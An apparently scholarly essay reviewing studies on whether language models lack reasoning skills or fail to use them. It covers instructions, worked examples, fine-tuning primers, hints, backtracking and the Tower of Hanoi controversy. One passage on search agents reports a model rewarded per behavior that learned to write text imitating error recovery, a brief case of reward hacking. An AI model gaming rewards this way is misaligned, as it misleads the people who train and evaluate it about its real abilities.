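*StrategyBench* (Tan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses separate models to write a strategy and to apply it. One model reads a few solved examples and writes a general strategy, then a second model gets that strategy and a new problem. With strategies written by four models of 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, a 4-billion-parameter model answered between 18.5% and 20.9% of the problems correctly. An 8-billion-parameter model given the same strategies answered between 15.0% and 17.7% correctly. The larger model's lower score is more likely due to making worse use of this kind of instruction than to having fewer skills.

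The effect of a written strategy also depends on the rest of the prompt. On numerical tasks, solved examples alone gave 34.3% accuracy and a written strategy alone gave 15.9%. Asking the model to reason step by step gave 57.3%, and adding the strategy to that request gave 69.6%. An experimenter who had tested the strategy only by itself would have concluded that it was useless or that the model could not execute it. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that a wrong answer in their benchmark may come from a bad strategy or from failing to understand and apply a good one.

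This problem is worst with base models, because requests in ordinary text don't always get fulfilled. After "Solve this by working backward", a base model may continue with another exercise or with advice for teachers. Reinforcement learning can make a model better at responding to requests without making it better at mathematics. If an instruction then helps the RL-trained model but not the base model, the reason may be that the RL-trained model follows instructions better, even if both models have the same mathematical skill.

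As a simple safeguard, the experimenter can test both models on an instruction that requires no skill, such as using a certain word in the first line. If the base model fails at that too, its failure to work backward on request is almost no evidence that it lacks the skill. The experimenter then needs to bring out the strategy without relying on the model to understand a request, and a worked example is often enough.

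## Showing the model examples of the strategy

Worked examples suit base models because following one only requires continuing the text. An experimenter writes a solved problem into the prompt, then a new problem, then the word "Solution:". Consecutive solutions on a page of exercises usually follow the same method, so the most likely continuation is a solution in the style of the first.

The layout still matters because base models need a suitable template (fixed text around the question) to answer a question instead of continuing the sentence, according to *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025). The Qwen2.5 base models are an exception and score about 60% higher without a template. An experimenter should try several layouts before concluding that a base model cannot follow an example.

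For the problem of the gambler's coins, the example might be about a baker who gives away half her rolls and then one more, does the same again, and has one left. The solution adds one and doubles to get 4 rolls, then repeats this to get 10. A model that reads this may well solve the coin problem. But the example contains both the idea of working backward and the exact arithmetic the coins require, so a model that had never worked backward could succeed by copying "add one and double".

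The central difficulty with priming is that an example may either remind the model of a skill or teach it the skill. Another example might describe someone who must arrive at 9:00 after a 15-minute walk and a 40-minute train ride, and who works backward to find that they have to leave at 8:05. This example involves no doubling, so if it helps with the coin problem as much as the baker example does, the model already knew the arithmetic.

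Priming a model by fine-tuning can teach it much more than priming it with examples in the prompt. Prompt examples affect the model only while they are in the prompt, whereas fine-tuning changes its parameters to make the text of the examples more probable. The fine-tuned model needs no examples in its prompt, but it is no longer the model the experimenter wanted to study. If it now uses the strategy well, it may have learned the skill from the fine-tuning.

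### Recognizing a task and learning one

Researchers first studied this problem with simple tasks, such as deciding whether a film review is positive. Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, put 16 examples in the prompt, each a text with its label, and then replaced the correct labels with random ones. Across six language models, each used in two ways, scores mostly fell by 5 points or less, a much smaller drop than expected if the models had been learning the task from the examples. Replacing the example texts with unrelated sentences did more harm, lowering scores by 3 to 16 points in three of four setups. The models apparently used the examples to identify the kind of text and answers involved, and could already match one to the other.

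Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, distinguished *task recognition*, in which a model identifies a task it already knows, from *task learning*, in which it picks up a new rule from the examples. They isolated recognition by giving the examples random labels. To isolate learning, they removed all description of the task and replaced the labels with arbitrary symbols, so that "positive" might be 0 in one prompt and 1 in another. With random labels, large models did about as well as small ones, and more examples did not help. With arbitrary symbols, performance improved with both model size and the number of examples. Given 16 examples, the largest GPT-3 and OPT models tested did as well with arbitrary symbols as with ordinary correct labels.

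*Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2024) later found that the two abilities compete while a model is learning to predict text. The stronger the competition, the worse the model is at using examples.

A large model can learn something new from its prompt, even though its parameters stay the same. It is unclear how far this applies to strategies, because a rule for labeling reviews is much simpler than a method for solving competition problems. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that the distinction between learning a task and recognizing one is blurry. A model might handle an arbitrary label by linking it to a concept it already has, which would be a sophisticated form of recognition.

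### The same twenty examples in the prompt and in training

Comparing the accuracy of a base model given worked examples with that of its RL-trained version would show what reinforcement learning adds, but published comparisons of this kind are hard to find. Du, Kisačanin and colleagues (2025), in *The Challenge of Teaching Reasoning to LLMs Without RL or Distillation*, come close, but they compare examples in the prompt with fine-tuning. They took 20 long solutions by QwQ-32B-Preview, a reasoning model that tries ideas, checks them and changes its approach. They either put these solutions in the prompt of the base model Qwen2.5-32B or fine-tuned the model on them for 50 steps, then tested it on 256 competition problems.

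The model's pass@1 was 5.4% with the examples in the prompt and 17.1% after fine-tuning on the same examples. Qwen2.5-Math-72B-Instruct, a larger model specialized in mathematics, scored 11.7%.

This doesn't show that fine-tuning gave the base model a skill it lacked. The solutions averaged about 3,500 tokens, so 20 of them make a prompt of about 70,000 tokens, and the model may have been bad at using a prompt that long. The comparison also omits the base model's score with no examples, so we can't tell whether the examples helped, did nothing or did harm. Trying one, two or five examples would have been more informative.

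Du and colleagues think that so few examples cannot teach a model much new knowledge, and that fine-tuning instead activated a way of reasoning the model was already capable of. Consistent with this, the model scored 21.2% after fine-tuning on 50 solutions with wrong final answers and 19.3% after fine-tuning on 50 correct ones. But the same procedure failed with the 7- and 14-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5. It also failed with the 32-billion-parameter version when people wrote the solutions. The model then scored only 3.9% to 5.5%, even when the writers had marked their changes of course with phrases such as "But wait...". If the model had only needed a reminder that it could check its work and start over, these examples should have helped too. Du and colleagues suspect that the writers' styles varied too much. Since the same model improved with other examples, the failure of one set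 is only weak evidence that a model lacks a skill.

### Backtracking in the Countdown game

In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) investigated why reinforcement learning helps some models much more than others. They trained two base models, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, on Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, a player given 25, 30, 3 and 4 can reach 32 with (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Both models started with similarly low scores and had identical training, but after 250 steps Qwen solved about 60% of the games and Llama about 30%.

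The researchers looked for four behaviors in the models' answers:

- *verification*, or checking a result;
- *backtracking*, or abandoning an approach that is failing;
- *subgoal setting*, or aiming for a useful intermediate number;
- *backward chaining*, or reasoning from the target back to the given numbers.

GPT-4o-mini counted how often each of four behaviors, including verification and backtracking, appeared. Before training, Qwen used all four more often than Llama. During training, Qwen's accuracy rose as it began to verify and backtrack more. Llama hardly used the four behaviors at any point, and even the much larger Llama-3.1-70B rarely backtracked.

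Reinforcement learning can only reward what a model writes. Each step of this training used about 1,000 answers, or roughly 256,000 over the whole run. If a model backtracks successfully in one answer out of a million, the training will probably never produce a case to reward, however well the model could backtrack if something made it start.

To test whether the missing behaviors were limiting Llama, Gandhi and colleagues primed it by fine-tuning. They generated examples by having a stronger model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, play Countdown using only prescribed behaviors. This produced five sets: one with backtracking alone, three that paired backtracking with one other behavior, and one with all four. They also made two control sets, one with the reasoning left empty and one with placeholder text as long as the reasoning in the four-behavior set. They fine-tuned Llama on 1,000 examples from a set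 for five passes, then applied the same reinforcement learning as before.

After priming with examples of the behaviors, Llama improved about as much as Qwen. With the control sets, it reached only 30% to 35%, so neither the format nor the extra length explains the gain. When the examples contained all four behaviors, reinforcement learning made backtracking and verification more common and the other two rarer. All five sets of behavior examples included backtracking, so the experiment does not show whether any of the other behaviors would have been enough alone.

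The researchers also made a set in which every solution had the right behaviors but a wrong final answer. After reinforcement learning, Llama did as well with these examples as with correct ones.

These results are good evidence that a model's habits before reinforcement learning affect how much it learns. They do not show that Llama could already backtrack well. It trained five times on each of 1,000 demonstrations by a much stronger model, in the same game used for the test, and then went through 250 steps of reinforcement learning. It could have learned to backtrack well at either stage.

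The examples with wrong answers don't rule this out. A Countdown attempt that misses its target can still contain what a model has to learn to backtrack well, namely correct sums, correct comparisons with the target, and sensible decisions about which step to return to. To find out what Llama could do beforehand, an experimenter would have to make the original model backtrack, perhaps by writing "That is too high, so go back" into its answer, and measure how often it continued correctly.

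### How many wrong turns to show

*How Much Backtracking is Enough?* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) varies the amount of backtracking in the examples. Computer programs wrote solutions to Countdown, Sudoku and Arc-1D puzzles and inserted a chosen number of wrong turns, each followed by a return to the last sound step. In Arc-1D, the model has to find the rule that turns one row of colored cells into another. The researchers took three models already trained to follow instructions, fine-tuned them on these solutions, and then applied reinforcement learning.

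| Puzzle | Wrong turns per example | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arc-1D | 0 | 90.1% | 94.1% | 91.5% |
| Arc-1D | 1 | 86.9% | 92.1% | 85.3% |
| Arc-1D | 2 | 86.1% | 89.3% | 87.2% |
| Arc-1D | 3 | 84.8% | 91.4% | 82.6% |
| Countdown | 0 | 38.9% | 38.6% | 37.6% |
| Countdown | 1 | 69.7% | 59.4% | 63.0% |
| Countdown | 2 | 60.8% | 57.7% | 48.2% |
| Countdown | 3 | 32.4% | 31.4% | 44.4% |
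| Sudoku | 0 | 14.4% | 11.8% | 9.6% |
| Sudoku | 1 | 0.0% | 20.8% | 23.4% |
| Sudoku | 5 | 28.9% | 32.1% | 25.2% |
| Sudoku | 10 | 0.0% | 28.0% | 26.9% |

Cai and colleagues conclude that harder puzzles call for more backtracking in the examples. The Countdown result is solid, since examples with one wrong turn worked best for all three models and for the newer Qwen3.5-2B. The Sudoku result is shakier, because one model scored 14%, 0%, 29% and 0% as the number of wrong turns rose, which probably means some training runs failed outright. Three puzzles are also too few to establish a rule about difficulty.

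Reinforcement learning without any examples brought Qwen2.5-3B to 47.9% on Countdown and 23.4% on Arc-1D, but did not improve its performance on Sudoku. Priming the model with examples that contained no wrong turns raised Arc-1D to 90.1%. Backtracking cannot explain this gain because the examples had none. The model more likely learned the puzzle's rules from them, since the program that wrote the solutions drew on a small pool of hand-written transformations and described them in words. Here priming seems mainly to have taught the model something new, rather than prompting it to use a skill it already had. On Countdown, by contrast, flawless examples left the model 9 points below its score without examples.

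Examples with backtracking also led to better results in a small test on MATH, a collection of competition problems. Qwen2.5-0.5B scored 25.7% after examples with one wrong turn and 20.8% after examples with none. But the examples with no wrong turns were MATH's own solutions, while a much stronger model had rewritten the others to add a mistake and a recovery. The rewriting may have helped in other ways, for instance by explaining the steps more fully.

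### Priming models that search the web

In *Beneficial Reasoning Behaviors in Agentic Search and Effective Post-Training to Obtain Them*, Jin, Paladugu and Xiong (2025) applied the idea to search agents, which answer a question by running a series of web searches. They compared successful and failed searches and identified four behaviors: checking information across sources, judging which sources are reliable, adapting the search to earlier results, and recovering from errors. They then fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B on searches by a stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. They chose the training examples in different ways but kept the amount of text similar (20,000 search steps). The scores below are averages over three tests.

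| Examples used for priming | Score after priming | Score after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.7 | 13.9 |
| Chosen at random | 12.5 | 18.4 |
| Correct final answer | 12.6 | 20.0 |
| All four behaviors | 11.8 | 22.3 |
| All four behaviors, correct answer | 11.3 | 23.6 |
| All four behaviors, wrong answer | 9.3 | 23.5 |

Right after priming, the examples with all four behaviors had no advantage over randomly chosen examples. The advantage appeared only after reinforcement learning. A researcher who tested the model before then would have missed it, and might have compared the model to the children who rehearsed without remembering more.

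Unlike Llama in the Countdown study, Qwen3-1.7B already showed each behavior in 18% to 40% of its searches before any training, so it could at least begin them. When Jin and colleagues skipped the examples and added a small reward for each behavior, error recovery rose from 40% of searches to 87%. But the model scored only 7.8 on GAIA, one of the three tests, compared with 16.3 after ordinary reinforcement learning. It had probably learned to write sentences that looked like error recovery, much as the model trained to write code had learned to add an empty code block.

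As in Countdown, the examples with wrong answers need to be treated with caution. A search can include several well-chosen queries and sound judgments about sources and still end in a wrong answer, and a model can learn from those steps.

### Taking the examples apart

Corrupting the content of the examples while keeping the strategy is one way to test whether they teach a model a new skill or prompt it to use one it already has. Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) did this in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, using 4,618 solutions by QwQ-32B-Preview. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on different versions of the solutions and averaged its accuracy over four mathematics tests.

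| Version of the examples | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 56.7% |
| Original solutions | 66.3% |
| Solutions with wrong final answers | 63.1% |
| 70% of digits replaced at random | 62.0% |
| All digits replaced at random | 2.7% |
| Reasoning steps in random order | 56.1% |
| Reasoning steps deleted, final explanation kept | 49.5% |

The model still gained 5 points from solutions in which most of the digits were random. It can hardly have learned arithmetic from those, so it must have had that part of the skill already. This is stronger evidence that the examples reminded the model of a skill it had than a gain from solutions with wrong final answers, because here the individual steps were corrupted too. But the examples still showed when to check a result and when to try something else, and the model could have learned that. Replacing every digit also destroyed the model's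 performance.

The small differences in the table are uncertain because one of the four tests, the 2024 AIME, has only 30 problems. Three of those problems account for 2.5 points of the 3.2-point difference between correct and wrong final answers.

Cai and colleagues also spoiled their examples by pairing each solution with the wrong puzzle. The solutions kept their form and their backtracking but had nothing to do with the question. Reinforcement learning then achieved almost nothing. One model trained this way imitated backtracking on a Countdown problem, wrote that its result matched the problem, and gave an answer that used the same number twice. Examples that show a strategy unconnected to the problem teach the wrong habit, so a poor result with them does not mean that the model lacks the skill.

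The opposite control keeps correct content and removes the strategy. Li and colleagues deleted the exploratory reasoning and kept only the clean explanation, which left the model worse than before fine-tuning. When they deleted two-thirds of the reasoning steps, the model used words such as "wait" 45 times as often as the original model and wrote answers 9 times as long, but its accuracy fell to 53.5%. Someone who measured adherence by counting such words would have concluded that the model had taken up the strategy.

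Yao, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Tailored Primitive Initialization is the Secret Key to Reinforcement Learning*, found something similar with logic puzzles about liars and with school mathematics. Small Qwen and Llama models did worse after reinforcement learning if they had first been fine-tuned on flawless solutions written by a program than if they had been fine-tuned on solutions that used the four behaviors from the Countdown study. This was true even though, on the mathematics problems, the program's solutions gave good scores right after fine-tuning. A 1-billion-parameter Llama model also ended up more accurate when the same number of examples contained more reasoning patterns, over a range from 4 to 25. Variety may help because it gives reinforcement learning more strategies to reinforce.

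Using examples from another domain, such as the train journey instead of the baker, removes most of what could teach the model to solve the test problems. Gandhi and colleagues' first examples all came from Countdown, so they took a step toward another domain by searching OpenWebMath, a collection of mathematical web pages, for documents with the four behaviors and documents with almost none. A larger Qwen model rewrote both groups as questions, thoughts and answers. They then trained Llama on 8.3 million tokens from one group or the other before reinforcement learning on Countdown. Llama did about as well as Qwen when its training documents contained the behaviors, but improved little when they didn't.

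Llama therefore did not need examples of the behaviors from the game itself. But 8.3 million tokens is enough text that it could have taught the model a general habit of checking and backtracking, rather than brought out one it already had. A clearer test would use a few examples from a distant subject and measure the effect before any reinforcement learning.

The number of examples needed also helps show whether they remind the model of a skill or teach it one. Performance should level off after a few examples if they are a reminder, but keep improving with more examples if they teach something new. The labeling experiments showed this pattern, with a flat curve for recognition and a rising one for learning. In the study by Du and colleagues, going from 20 to 50 examples raised pass@1 only from 17.1% to 19.3%, which looks more like a reminder. Reinforcement learning can work with even fewer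 examples. In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025), training on a single problem raised the average score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B by 17.8 points, and four problems worked as well as the full set of about 1,200. One problem cannot teach much mathematics, although the model writes many different attempts at it and may learn from those. *Boosting Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Randomly Selected Few-Shot Guidance* (2026) adds a few worked examples to reinforcement learning, which raised the average score from 39.8 to 42.4.

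The shape of the curve does not prove whether the model already had the skill. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) distinguishes eliciting an existing ability from teaching a new one, and argues that neither accuracy nor the number of examples cleanly separates the two. A model can learn a simple new trick from three examples, but may need thousands to break a habit of answering immediately, even if it could always have done better. A curve that levels off early is stronger evidence of an existing skill when the examples come from another domain or contain mostly wrong numbers, because such examples contain little to learn.

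## Giving a correct hint, from a single idea to the full procedure

A worked example shows a model how to solve a different problem, so the model still has to notice that the same method applies to the one it was given. A hint about the given problem removes that step. The writer of an oracle hint knows a correct solution and can reveal as much of it as the experiment needs.

### One problem, five hints

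A problem from the 2013 USA Junior Mathematical Olympiad is about the ways to write a number as a sum of powers of two (1, 2, 4, 8 and so on), where different orders count separately. There are three ways to write 3 (2 + 1, 1 + 2 and 1 + 1 + 1) and six ways to write 4. The task is to find the smallest number above 2013 that can be written in an odd number of ways.

Every such sum begins with some power of two. A sum for 7 is either a 1 followed by a sum for 6, a 2 followed by a sum for 5, or a 4 followed by a sum for 3, so there are 18 + 10 + 3 = 31 ways. Continuing this way, the solver finds that the count is odd for 1, 3, 7 and 15, each one less than a power of two. The pattern continues, and the first such number after 2013 is 2047.

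| Kind of hint | Hint | What the model still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Name of a method | "Use parity." | Find a way to relate each count to smaller ones, then everything below |
| Key idea | "Sort the sums by their first term, and track only whether each count is odd or even." | Write the rule for the counts, decide to try small numbers, spot the pattern |
| Ordered steps | "Write each count in terms of smaller ones. Find which counts up to 15 are odd. Look for a pattern. Apply it above 2013." | Carry out each step |
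| Intermediate result | "Up to 15, the count is odd only for 1, 3, 7 and 15." | Spot the pattern and extend it |
| Complete procedure | "Start with 1, double until you pass 2014, then subtract 1." | Eleven doublings and a subtraction |

The first hint in this series that lets a model succeed suggests what it was missing. If it fails when given the name of the method but succeeds when given the key idea, it could do the counting but had not thought of sorting the sums by their first term. If it fails until it is given the list 1, 3, 7, 15, it more likely makes mistakes when working out the small cases.

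A complete procedure can still leave a lot of work. The experimenter could instead tell the model to go through the numbers one by one, add up the earlier counts that the rule calls for, note whether the total is odd or even, and stop at the first odd total after 2013. The model then has no choices to make, but it has to fill in about 2,000 rows with up to eleven terms each. It could easily fail at this and still solve the problem when given only the key idea.

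### When the hint contains part of the answer

A hint *leaks* when it supplies part of the solution that the experimenter meant the model to produce. A hint that tests strategy selection should name the strategy and reveal as little else as possible. If it also supplies some of the work, success no longer shows that the model could have done that work.

The olympiad problem is a real example of this. *Strategy Executability in Mathematical Reasoning* gave models short strategies taken from solved problems. One strategy for this problem was to characterize when the count is odd, with the remark that this is often when n = 2^k − 1, which is the whole pattern. In the published solution, the model worked out a few small cases, saw that they fit, and answered 2047. This showed that it could check a formula against examples and find the next power of two. The model didn't prove the pattern, and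 a grader who looks only at the final answer wouldn't require a proof.

An experimenter can test whether a hint leaks the answer by using it on a second problem that needs the same strategy but has a different answer. If the sums in the second problem use powers of three, the advice to sort them by first term and track parity still works, but the formula 2^k − 1 is wrong. A hint that helps only on the original problem has probably leaked the answer. The experimenter can also give the hint to a model known to be bad at the method. If that model's accuracy also jumps, the improvement comes from the hint rather than from skill the model already had.

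### Random and misleading hints

An experiment that gives correct hints should also test other hints for comparison, for the same reason that an experiment with instructions needs a placebo. *Give me a hint* (Agrawal, Singla and colleagues, 2024), an early example, tested 11 models on 700 problems from the MATH collection, 100 from each of seven topics. Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote a hint for each problem after seeing the question and the final answer, so some hints may have given away the answer. The researchers also tried deliberately misleading hints and hints from other problems.

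| Models | No hint | Correct hint | Misleading hint | Hint for another problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 2 billion parameters | 33.1% | 36.9% | 31.4% | 23.1% |
| Base models | 53.9% | 51.0% | 49.0% | 28.7% |
| Trained to follow instructions | 54.7% | 56.0% | 49.9% | 49.7% |
| Specialized in mathematics | 61.8% | 64.9% | 55.8% | 58.3% |
| Closed models | 66.9% | 71.9% | 65.6% | 69.3% |

Correct hints lowered the accuracy of the base models. Agrawal and colleagues attribute this to the models' limited ability to follow instructions, so hints have the same drawback for base models as instructions that name a strategy.

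The measured effect of a correct hint depends heavily on the comparison. Base models did worse with the correct hint than with no hint, and much worse still with a hint for another problem. They did 22 points better with the correct hint than with the unrelated one, so an experiment with only those two conditions would have appeared to show a large benefit. An unrelated hint is a poor placebo because it can lead the model to work on the wrong thing. For small and base models, it was even more harmful than a misleading hint, perhaps because a misleading hint at least concerns the right problem.

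With the closed models, by contrast, an unrelated hint raised accuracy by 2.4 points, about half as much as a correct one. With two models and 700 problems, this could be partly chance, but it suggests that not all of the 5-point gain from correct hints came from their content. The safest design compares a correct hint with an unrelated hint, a harmless irrelevant sentence, and the bare problem.

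### Success depends on the model and the wording

Even a correct hint that doesn't give away the answer can help one model and not another. *Strategy Executability in Mathematical Reasoning* examines this with 4,895 competition problems, each with one solution by a person and one by a model. The researchers had a language model extract strategies from each solution, usually three to five, and sorted these into 30 types, such as case analysis, symmetry and prime factorization. They then gave Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B each problem with a single strategy as the only hint, and recorded whether the final answer was right.

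They define the *executability* of a strategy as

U(s | x; m, π) = P(success = 1 | x, s, m, π).

Here x is the problem, s is the strategy, m is the model, and π is the protocol, which includes the prompt wording, the sampling randomness and the maximum text length. U is the chance that m solves x when given s under π.

Under this definition, "the model can work backward" is incomplete because U depends on how the hint describes working backward. The same model may have a U of 0.8 with one description and 0.3 with another, and neither is the true value. The high value shows that the model can work backward under some conditions, while the low value shows only that one wording failed. To make a good case that a model lacks a skill, an experimenter has to try several wordings and protocols and find that none works.

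The results show signs of this dependence. Case analysis and coordinate methods often led to more correct answers when the hint came from a model's solution than when it came from a person's. For similar triangles and prime factorization, hints from people worked better. Hints from both sources carried the same label, so part of the difference may come from how they describe the strategy. The choice of problems may also contribute, since people and models do not use similar triangles on the same problems.

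U is a success rate, so it can overstate unused skill by counting successes the model would have had without the hint. If a model solves an easy problem 90% of the time without help, every harmless hint will have a U of about 0.9. The useful measure is the gain, which is U minus the success rate with a placebo hint.

The researchers emphasize a gap between how often a strategy appears in correct solutions and how well it works as a hint. To measure it, they scale both quantities to a common range and average the absolute difference over strategies. The gap was smaller for stronger models: 0.238 for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, 0.221 for Qwen3-8B, 0.205 for Qwen3-14B, 0.186 for GPT-4.1 and 0.173 for GPT-5.1. It was largest for certain kinds of problems, including equations whose unknown is a function.

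This gap shows that an experimenter can't pick hints by counting which strategies appear most in good solutions. A common strategy can be useless as a hint if it is a routine first step that the model would have taken anyway. The gap doesn't show that models choose badly, because a strategy can be rare when few problems call for it and still work nearly every time on those that do.

A single strategy may also not be enough. The researchers describe a problem on which neither a structural idea from a person nor a procedure from a model worked alone, but the two together led to a correct answer. A model that fails with either hint alone might appear to lack both skills.

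Hints can also help a model carry out a method, which complicates the claim that they only help it choose one. On Qwen3-14B's wrong answers, hints from people mainly reduced failures to find the right structure, such as a missing split into cases, while hints from models mainly reduced algebra mistakes. If a procedural hint prevents algebra mistakes, part of its benefit comes from making the work easier.

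### A dozen hints in order

A series of hints can go further and lead the model through a whole solution. In *HintMR*, Hossain, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.2 break solutions into steps and write a hint for each, without revealing the final answer. People then checked and rewrote the hints. Problems from the 2024 AIME, a high-school competition, had 12 hints on average. The model being tested received one hint at a time and revised its work after each.

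| Model | Solved without hints | Solved with GPT-5.2's hints |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 6 of 29 | 20 of 29 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | 4 of 29 | 12 of 29 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0 of 29 | 13 of 29 |
| Phi-4-mini-reasoning | 2 of 29 | 6 of 29 |

Hossain and colleagues see the gains as a sign of hidden reasoning ability, but the results show only that the models could often do short pieces of the work after 12 hints had settled most of the strategy. A claim about unused skill would normally mean that a model could have carried the solution through from one good idea. The researchers also measured how performance improved as the number of hints rose, which is more informative than the final result because it shows how much help a model needs.

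The scores without hints are probably too low. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B is a reasoning model that normally writes at length, yet its unaided answers to the 2024 problems averaged only 929 tokens. On 15 problems from the 2025 AIME, it scored 13.3% when the researchers took the most common of eight answers. *Strategy Executability in Mathematical Reasoning* reports 48.7% on the 2025 AIME for the same model and method, with a limit of 32,768 tokens. Some of the gain from hints may therefore have come from working in a dozen rounds instead of giving one short answer. The researchers could have measured this with a series of empty hints, such as "Continue with the next step".

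Taking the most common of eight answers did not raise the model's score on the 2024 problems, so extra tries cannot explain the gain. The quality of the hints also mattered. On a set of 75 olympiad-style problems, hints from an ordinary small model lowered Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct's score from 35 correct answers to 27. After the same small model was trained on 101 problems with GPT-5.2's hints, its hints raised the score to 44. On the 2025 AIME problems, even GPT-5.2's hints raised DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's score only from 2 correct answers to 3. Hossain and colleagues point to the difficulty and small number of these problems. GPT-5.2 may also have written worse hints because it had only the final answers, without solutions.

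### Intermediate answers, correct or not

The experimenter can also give the model finished parts of the solution instead of telling it what to do next. Tu, Li and Wen (2026), in *H²R*, built a set of 151 exam problems for this purpose. Each problem defines a new concept and asks three questions of increasing difficulty, where the first two answers help with the third question. One problem describes sequences of points on an 8-by-8 grid in which every step moves 3 units along one axis and 4 along the other. The first question asks for the point that follows (3, 3), the second whether two particular points can occur in the same sequence of a certain type, and the third for a proof that no sequence contains all 64 points.

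The researchers tested eight models on the third question. A correct solution to the first question raised accuracy by 5.5 points on average, and a correct solution to the second raised it by 8.0. Model-generated solutions to both questions, errors included, helped more than either correct solution alone. Correct solutions to both helped most for all eight models.

The difference between the last two conditions measures what errors in the earlier answers cost. For a closer look, Tu and colleagues sorted Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's attempts by whether the generated answers were right. It answered the third question correctly 57.1% of the time when both were right, 33.3% when only the first was wrong, 38.1% when only the second was wrong, and 23.8% when both were wrong. (The paper is inconsistent about the source of these answers. In some places it is the tested model, in others the stronger model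 o3-mini.)

They conclude that the main obstacle is producing reliable intermediate results, not using them. The sorted figures support this only weakly, because problems with easy first and second questions probably have an easier third question too. The 33-point difference between two right answers and two wrong ones therefore reflects both the effect of the errors and the difficulty of the problems. To separate these, an experimenter would have to insert right and wrong intermediate answers into the same problem.

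However, they also found that before any training, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct reached only about 30% accuracy on the third question, even when given correct solutions to the first two, which supplied every intermediate result. For this model, the last part of the problem was a bigger obstacle than the earlier parts.

Tu and colleagues also used the hints during reinforcement learning on 105 of the problems and tested the trained models without hints on the other 46. Qwen3-4B-Instruct scored 32.9% after training without hints and 32.6% after training with random hints taken from other problems. It scored 41.3% after training with the right hints in reverse order and without labels, and 47.8% with generated hints in the proper order. Two other models showed the same ranking, apart from small differences between no hints and random hints, so both the content and the order of the hints mattered.

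### Handing over the whole algorithm

The fullest hint is the complete procedure, which in principle leaves the model only to execute it. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) gave this kind of hint for the Tower of Hanoi in *The Illusion of Thinking*. The puzzle has three pegs and a stack of disks on the first, in order of size with the largest at the bottom. The player has to move the stack to the third peg, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The standard method is to move all disks but the largest to the middle peg, move the largest to the third, and then move the others on top of it, using the same method for each smaller stack. For n disks this takes 2^n − 1 moves, which is 127 for seven disks, 255 for eight and 1,023 for ten.

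The researchers tested reasoning models from early 2025, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, with 25 samples for each puzzle size. The models had to list every move. They did well with few disks but failed almost completely with more. Communications of the ACM's *A Knockout Blow for LLMs* reports that Claude scored just under 80% with seven disks and close to zero with eight. Adding the algorithm to the prompt, written as a short program in plain words, did not improve performance, and the models still failed at about the same puzzle size.

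Shojaee and colleagues found this surprising because following a method should take much less computation than finding one. But the models probably knew the method already, since the Tower of Hanoi is a standard exercise in programming textbooks. If so, the free and forced conditions were nearly the same experiment, and we would expect equal scores. The comparison suggests that the models' choice of strategy did not limit their performance on this puzzle.

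To answer this objection, the researchers repeated the test with a less familiar puzzle, Checker Jumping, in which red and blue checkers on a line have to change places. Supplying the algorithm did not help there either. However, the algorithm was to try every possible move and back up when stuck, which specifies how to search but leaves most choices of move open. A rule that gives the next move directly would have tested execution better.

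The form of the algorithm may matter in the Tower of Hanoi too. The supplied program keeps calling itself on smaller stacks, so a model that follows it has to remember which larger tasks it has not finished. An equivalent method alternates between moving the smallest disk to the next peg in a fixed direction and making the only legal move that doesn't involve that disk. This produces the same moves, but the model has to keep track only of the disks. A model might fail with the first description and succeed with the second, just as U can differ between two wordings of a strategy. The prompt also told the models only that they could use the algorithm, and the researchers do not report how often the models did.

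### The dispute over output limits

Critics argued that the models failed for reasons unrelated to reasoning. *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025) points out that long lists of moves run into limits on answer length, and argues that models choose to stop before reaching those limits. One model did write that it would stop to avoid making the answer too long. Lawsen acknowledges that the limit itself can't be the cause, since the models broke down before nine disks and a limit of 64,000 tokens, at about 10 tokens per move, leaves room for 12 or 13.

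Shojaee and colleagues replied in a revised version of their paper. With eight disks, the first wrong move typically came after about 40 or 50 of the 255 moves. Early stopping does not explain these failures, because an answer that breaks off early contains no wrong move. The researchers also ran DeepSeek-R1 without random sampling, to check whether an unlucky random choice was occasionally spoiling long answers. Without sampling, the model failed with eight or more disks, whereas with sampling it had solved 18.2% of the eight-disk puzzles.

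Lawsen also asked several models to write a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks. In a small number of trials, nearly all the programs were correct. This is good evidence that the models knew the method, but not that they could carry it out for 32,767 moves, since the computer running the program does that. The results of the two experiments are compatible, because the models knew the strategy but could not reliably execute it at length.

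Another criticism concerned a different puzzle in the same paper, in which pairs of people cross a river. Lawsen noticed that the puzzle has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three, so the models had lost points on cases that no one could solve. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) makes the same objection, and Khan, Madhavan and Natarajan (2025), in *A Comment on "The Illusion of Thinking"*, also attribute part of the collapse to flaws in the experiment. Shojaee and colleagues removed the impossible cases and noted that most models already failed with three pairs, which takes 11 moves.

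Claude's success rate on the Tower of Hanoi fell almost to zero, too sudden a drop to be explained by a constant error rate per move. At a constant rate, a model that solved seven disks 80% of the time would solve eight disks, with twice as many moves, about 64% of the time. Either Claude's error rate rose as the list of moves grew, or it started doing something different.

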